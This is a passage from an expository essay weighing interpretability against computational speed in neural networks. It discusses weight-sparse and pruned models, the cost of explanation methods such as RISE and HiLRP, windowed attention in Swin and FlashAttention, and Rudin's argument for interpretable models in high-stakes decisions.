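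They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 in this way. The accumulated errors raised the loss to 3.90, but brief training of the remaining entries lowered it to 3.44. A weight-sparse model that they trained from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but used 2.9 billion tokens of text, about 140 times the 20.6 million used for the rewritten model. This comparison leaves out GPT-2's original training, which is fair for someone who already has a model to explain. But the rewritten matrices were far less sparse than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, in which one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They had only about 68 per cent fewer nonzero weights than the originals.

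On two of four tasks, the rewritten model's circuits were about as small as the weight-sparse model's. On the other two, removing the weight-sparse model's circuit barely affected performance, so only the rewritten model had a circuit that passed the necessity test. In a separate test on one matrix, exact factorisations without zeros needed more edges for the same result, so the zeros, and not just the division into units, make the circuits smaller.

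Pruning a trained model takes even less computation, but it doesn't seem to make the model easier to read. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from an image classifier and looked for the circuit behind each of 100 classes. Zhang limited the normalization layers so that they couldn't amplify the surviving nodes, and compared circuits that matched their own models equally well. In the original model, a circuit contained 15.0 per cent of all nodes, or about 11,000. In the models pruned with the main method, Wanda, a circuit contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. The pruned circuits had 3 to 9 times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

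This suggests that a network has to learn under the limit, or at least adapt to it, before its computation becomes simpler. Zhang's study also differs from Gao and colleagues' in using images and much milder sparsity. Without the limit on normalization, the most heavily pruned models would have appeared to have smaller circuits, which is a reason to repeat the language-model comparisons with the same precaution.

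Limiting activations instead of weights may also make a network readable without making it much larger. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLPs keep only their most active neurons for each token. Its neurons scored 0.866 on an automated test of how well a description fits them, and a moderate increase in width made up for the accuracy lost to extreme sparsity.

Special training might be unnecessary for some purposes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models describe a computation about as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do, and traced circuits directly through these neurons. If that holds widely, much of the difficulty of interpreting dense models may come from the choice of units and not from the models themselves. But they compared neurons with autoencoders,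 not with weight-sparse models. The commenter who proposed adversarial pruning also suspects that recent work on neurons has the same weakness as Drori's circuits, but has not checked.

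## Must speed be traded against explainability?

Speed can conflict with explainability in three ways, and people who argue about the conflict often have different ones in mind.

An optimisation may limit access to a network's internals. For example, a fused attention kernel does not store the full attention matrix, so anyone who wants to inspect the matrix has to recompute it. This takes extra time but does not make the computation harder to understand.

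An optimisation may also make the computation more complex. Superposition and Swin's merges both do this, and rerunning the model in a slower mode does not undo either. Sometimes an optimisation simplifies the computation instead. For example, NesT's fixed blocks cut off most routes between distant patches.

Finally, generating an explanation also takes computing time, usually less with a faster model.

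### What it costs to explain one image

Suppose a model needs 4.5 billion operations per image, as Swin-T does. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix in the forward pass, and multiplies the gradient by that matrix's transpose in the backward pass. A backward pass to the pixels therefore takes about as many operations as a forward pass. Rollout doesn't run on Swin, so the rollout row describes a plain transformer of the same size.

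| Method | Passes through the model | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1 forward | about 4.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward to the last feature map | 4.5 to 9 |
| HiLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward to the pixels | about 9 |
| RISE, 4,000 masks | 4,000 forward | 18,000 |

The number of passes is only a rough guide to running time. On a plain ViT, RISE with 2,000 masks took about 12 times as long as relevance propagation, although it made about 1,000 times as many passes. One likely reason is that the masked images don't depend on each other, so a processor can handle many at once.

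If a black-box method makes n predictions that take t seconds each, the explanation takes about n × t seconds. At the speeds that Liu and colleagues measured, a RISE explanation with 4,000 masked images takes 5.3 seconds on Swin-T and 8.2 seconds on their version with a window centred on each token. The design that made Swin faster therefore speeds up the explanation in the same proportion. A user could instead use the time saved to run more masks, though doubling their number reduces the random error by only about 29 per cent.

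A RISE explanation takes as much computation as 4,000 predictions, however fast the model is. A factory that explained one prediction in 1,000 this way would use four times as much computation on explanations as on predictions. At one in 100,000, explanations would add 4 per cent to the computation used for predictions. Jia and colleagues suggest RISE for offline audits, and rollout where the budget is small or an operator is waiting for the explanation.

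Extra computation doesn't guarantee a better map. On the industrial photographs, where Grad-CAM beat RISE on Swin, Jia and colleagues also tried RISE with a finer mask grid of 16 by 16 cells instead of 8 by 8. Its deletion score on Swin worsened from 0.709 to 0.855, though they tested the finer grid on fewer images.

RISE benefits from every optimisation because it uses only the model's outputs. Rollout needs the attention matrices, so it gains nothing from a fused kernel. A faster model also does not reduce the human work of deriving a propagation rule for a new kind of layer or interpreting a circuit by hand.

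### Is the trade built in?

The argument that simple computations must be slow is that hardware is better suited to dense blocks of numbers and that training rewards superposition. The best example is Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, which need at least 100 times more computation than dense ones.

Requiring a model to be interpretable rules out some of the models that training could otherwise choose. The best remaining model can't be better than the best overall, but it can be just as good. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) points out that accuracy and interpretability conflict only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) shows how every possible relationship between the two can arise. The same logic applies to speed, so the constraint alone doesn't determine whether interpretable models have to be slow.

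*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) argues that interpretability trades off against expressivity, the range of functions a model can approximate, and that a highly complex model is uninterpretable by definition. Even if that is right, it does not show that interpretability must be traded against speed. A windowed attention layer can represent fewer patterns of attention than a global one and also runs faster, so by this argument the faster layer would be more interpretable.

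Singh rates 21 attention methods for efficiency, expressiveness and interpretability, and concludes that none combines the best levels of all three. But the ratings do not show a conflict between speed and interpretability. Across the 21 methods, the efficiency and interpretability scores have almost no correlation (about −0.07). Swin scores higher than the standard transformer on both efficiency (8 against 4) and interpretability (8 against 6), and lower only on expressiveness (8 against 10). The ratings are too rough to settle the question, however. When Singh shifted the scores at random by up to one point, a method's overall rank changed by more than one place in about two thirds of the trials.

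### Has faster exact attention made windows unnecessary?

Engineers adopted attention windows because they save both arithmetic and memory. FlashAttention greatly reduces the memory that exact attention needs but not the arithmetic, so it weakens only the memory reason for using windows.

The amount of computation saved by restricting attention to windows depends on the number of tokens. A plain vision transformer with 16-pixel patches divides a 224-pixel image into 196 tokens. If each token is a vector of 384 numbers, an attention layer needs about 116 million operations to multiply the tokens by its four weight matrices and 29.5 million for the interactions between pairs of tokens. Windows of 49 tokens would save only 15 per cent of the total. With a 1,024-pixel image, the pairwise interactions account for 12.9 billion of the 15.3 billion operations, and the same windows would save more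 than 80 per cent of the total.

*FLASHSWIN* (Kataria, Sabin and colleagues, 2026) uses a fused kernel inside Swin's windows. Swin adds a learned position term to every attention score, which requires the full table of scores that the kernel avoids storing, so the new model encodes position by rotating the queries and keys instead. When the windows were widened from 8 by 8 tokens to 32 by 32, the model's training memory stayed at 12.4 GB, while Swin-T's rose from 15.7 to 90.1 GB. With the wider windows, the model ran 2.4 times as fast as Swin-T.

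With 8 by 8 windows, Swin-T was slightly faster. *Flash Window Attention* (2025) notes that a window of 49 tokens is too short for FlashAttention's tiling to help, because the whole attention matrix already fits in the processor's fast memory. The amount of arithmetic also still limits speed. The most accurate small model that Kataria and colleagues report uses 2-pixel patches and wide windows. It scored 84.1 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 82.3 for their standard version, but needed 37.4 billion operations per image instead of 5.9 billion.

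With wide windows, an investigator can rule out far fewer influences between distant patches. A 256-pixel image with 4-pixel patches has 64 by 64 tokens, so if windows are 32 by 32, only four cover the first stage and a single window covers the whole grid from the second stage on. Widening the windows also doesn't remove the merges that prevent rollout.

A plain backbone would remove the merges too. The backbone is the main network that extracts features, to which engineers attach task-specific parts. Hierarchical backbones suit object detection because their stages supply feature maps at several scales, for objects of different sizes. *Exploring Plain Vision Transformer Backbones for Object Detection* (2022) built detectors on plain transformers instead, so that researchers could pretrain a backbone without designing it around detection. The results were strong, though according to the paper,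 its pretraining method may account for part of them.

Researchers have nevertheless kept designing windowed hierarchies. *Iwin Transformer* (2025) introduces another, and cites earlier work on sparse attention to argue that images often don't need full global attention. On Jia and colleagues' industrial photographs, Swin reached a balanced accuracy of 93.7 per cent and the plain ViT 87.2, but Swin has about five times as many weights, so the comparison is weak evidence about the hierarchy itself. Speed is still a good reason to choose windows over a plain model for large images and fine detail, but it is now a weak one for classifying small images.

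### Can efficient sparsity help?

Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that sparser routing in mixture-of-experts models may make them more interpretable without sacrificing performance, which challenges the assumption that interpretability and capability are fundamentally at odds. The idea is attractive because an investigator can be certain that a skipped expert played no part in the direct computation for a token, and no heatmap gives that certainty.

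However, the router's choice still needs explaining, and the experts that did run may be as hard to interpret as any dense layer. The toy models also don't fully support the claim about performance, because the dense network had a lower loss.

*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) argues that pruning and quantization make a black box smaller or faster but no more interpretable. This is consistent with the pruned image classifiers whose circuits contained no fewer nodes than before. The paper works with networks built from logic operations such as AND and OR, which researchers claim are both interpretable and efficient to run. Although a single logic gate is easy to read, a person would still have to work out what a large number of them compute together.

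Both views can be right about different kinds of sparsity, because pruning usually happens after a network has learned its computation, while experts and logic gates affect how it learns.

### Have the tools fallen behind?

Nishankar and colleagues blame explanation methods. Most of these methods assume the original vision transformer, with one fixed grid of tokens and global attention, but designers moved away from that layout within about three years. Barez and colleagues argue more broadly that methods for understanding internal mechanisms have lagged behind what models can do, and that the gap may widen as models grow.

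If the problem is that explanation tools lag behind new architectures, a better tool should fix it without any change to the model. HiLRP largely fixed it for Swin's windows and merges, because the new architectures mostly rearrange old operations. Singh's interpretability ratings may partly reflect the same lag, since Singh says they mainly measure which tools and theories exist for each design. Mamba gets only 5 because it has no attention weights to analyse, yet relevance propagation already works on it.

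However, some of the difficulty comes from the models themselves. Nishankar and colleagues tried treating the image-wide average in MobileViT-v2 as a constant, by analogy with their rule for other normalization layers, but the resulting maps located objects less well and conserved relevance no better. Later tools also cannot undo the averaging in a merged token.

Nishankar and colleagues suggest that designers check each block against the paper's four types of operation, because a block that doesn't fit them has no defined way to pass relevance back. Jia and colleagues want engineers to choose the explanation method together with the architecture. Both proposals would stop the tools from falling behind again, but model designers would have to do some of the work.

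### Interpretable models instead of explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions such as those about bail or medical treatment should use models that people can understand directly, rather than a black box explained by a second model. The second model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If it is wrong for one case in ten, a user can't know which explanations to trust.

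Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. Three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from a Florida county. Rudin explains such results by the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that fit the data about equally well. If this set is large, it probably includes a simple model.

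Other evidence suggests that simple, transparent models can also perform nearly as well as complex ones on tabular data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts that Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models, told the statistician Leo Breiman two decades ago that simple models could match complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks, in which the best opaque method beat the main transparent one by an average of less than 5 per cent in accuracy.

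Rudin argues that some accurate models are also interpretable, but this does not settle whether any of them are fast, and an engineer needs all three properties. A set of equally accurate models might include a fast opaque one and a slow interpretable one, but none that is both fast and interpretable.

It also matters whether "fast" refers to finding a model or to running it. The three rules run almost instantly, but finding the best rules is hard. Rudin's method minimises

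(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is how much error one is willing to accept to remove a rule. For a points-based score with 20 variables, each worth a whole number of points between −10 and 10, there are 21²⁰ possible models, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Clever algorithms avoid checking them all, and the search for the three rules took less than a minute. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still reports that an algorithm for finding optimal sparse decision trees took up to 100 times as long as ordinary tree methods.

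Rudin accepts the extra computation because a flawed model in a high-stakes decision does more harm than added computing time. This argument is persuasive when a model is trained once and the result is a short list of rules. It is less persuasive for a language model that needs 100 times more computation for every answer.

For images, Rudin's example is a network that compares parts of a picture with learned prototypes, such as the head of a particular bird species, and adds up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary deep networks they are built on. But the prototypes form an extra layer at the end of the ordinary network, so they save no time, and the earlier layers remain hard to interpret.

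*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an explanation can be useful without copying the model's reasoning, just as doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgment. The paper cites a study in which heatmaps made radiologists working with an AI system 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions, and another in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change. It also acknowledges studies in which explanations made people rely too much on the system or perform worse. The paper therefore argues that post-hoc explanations are useful under some conditions, which does not refute Rudin's point about faithfulness.

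*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* also describes a study by Andrew Bell and colleagues that challenges both sides. The study looked at real policy problems and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, as Rudin would expect. But it also found that the interpretable models weren't inherently easier to explain.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to a second model that imitates the first. Relevance propagation uses the network's own weights instead of building a second model, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Rudin's separate objection to heatmaps still does. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a photograph of a dog, so they show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. HiLRP's maps for two classes on Swin are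 near mirror images of each other and have much the same limitation.
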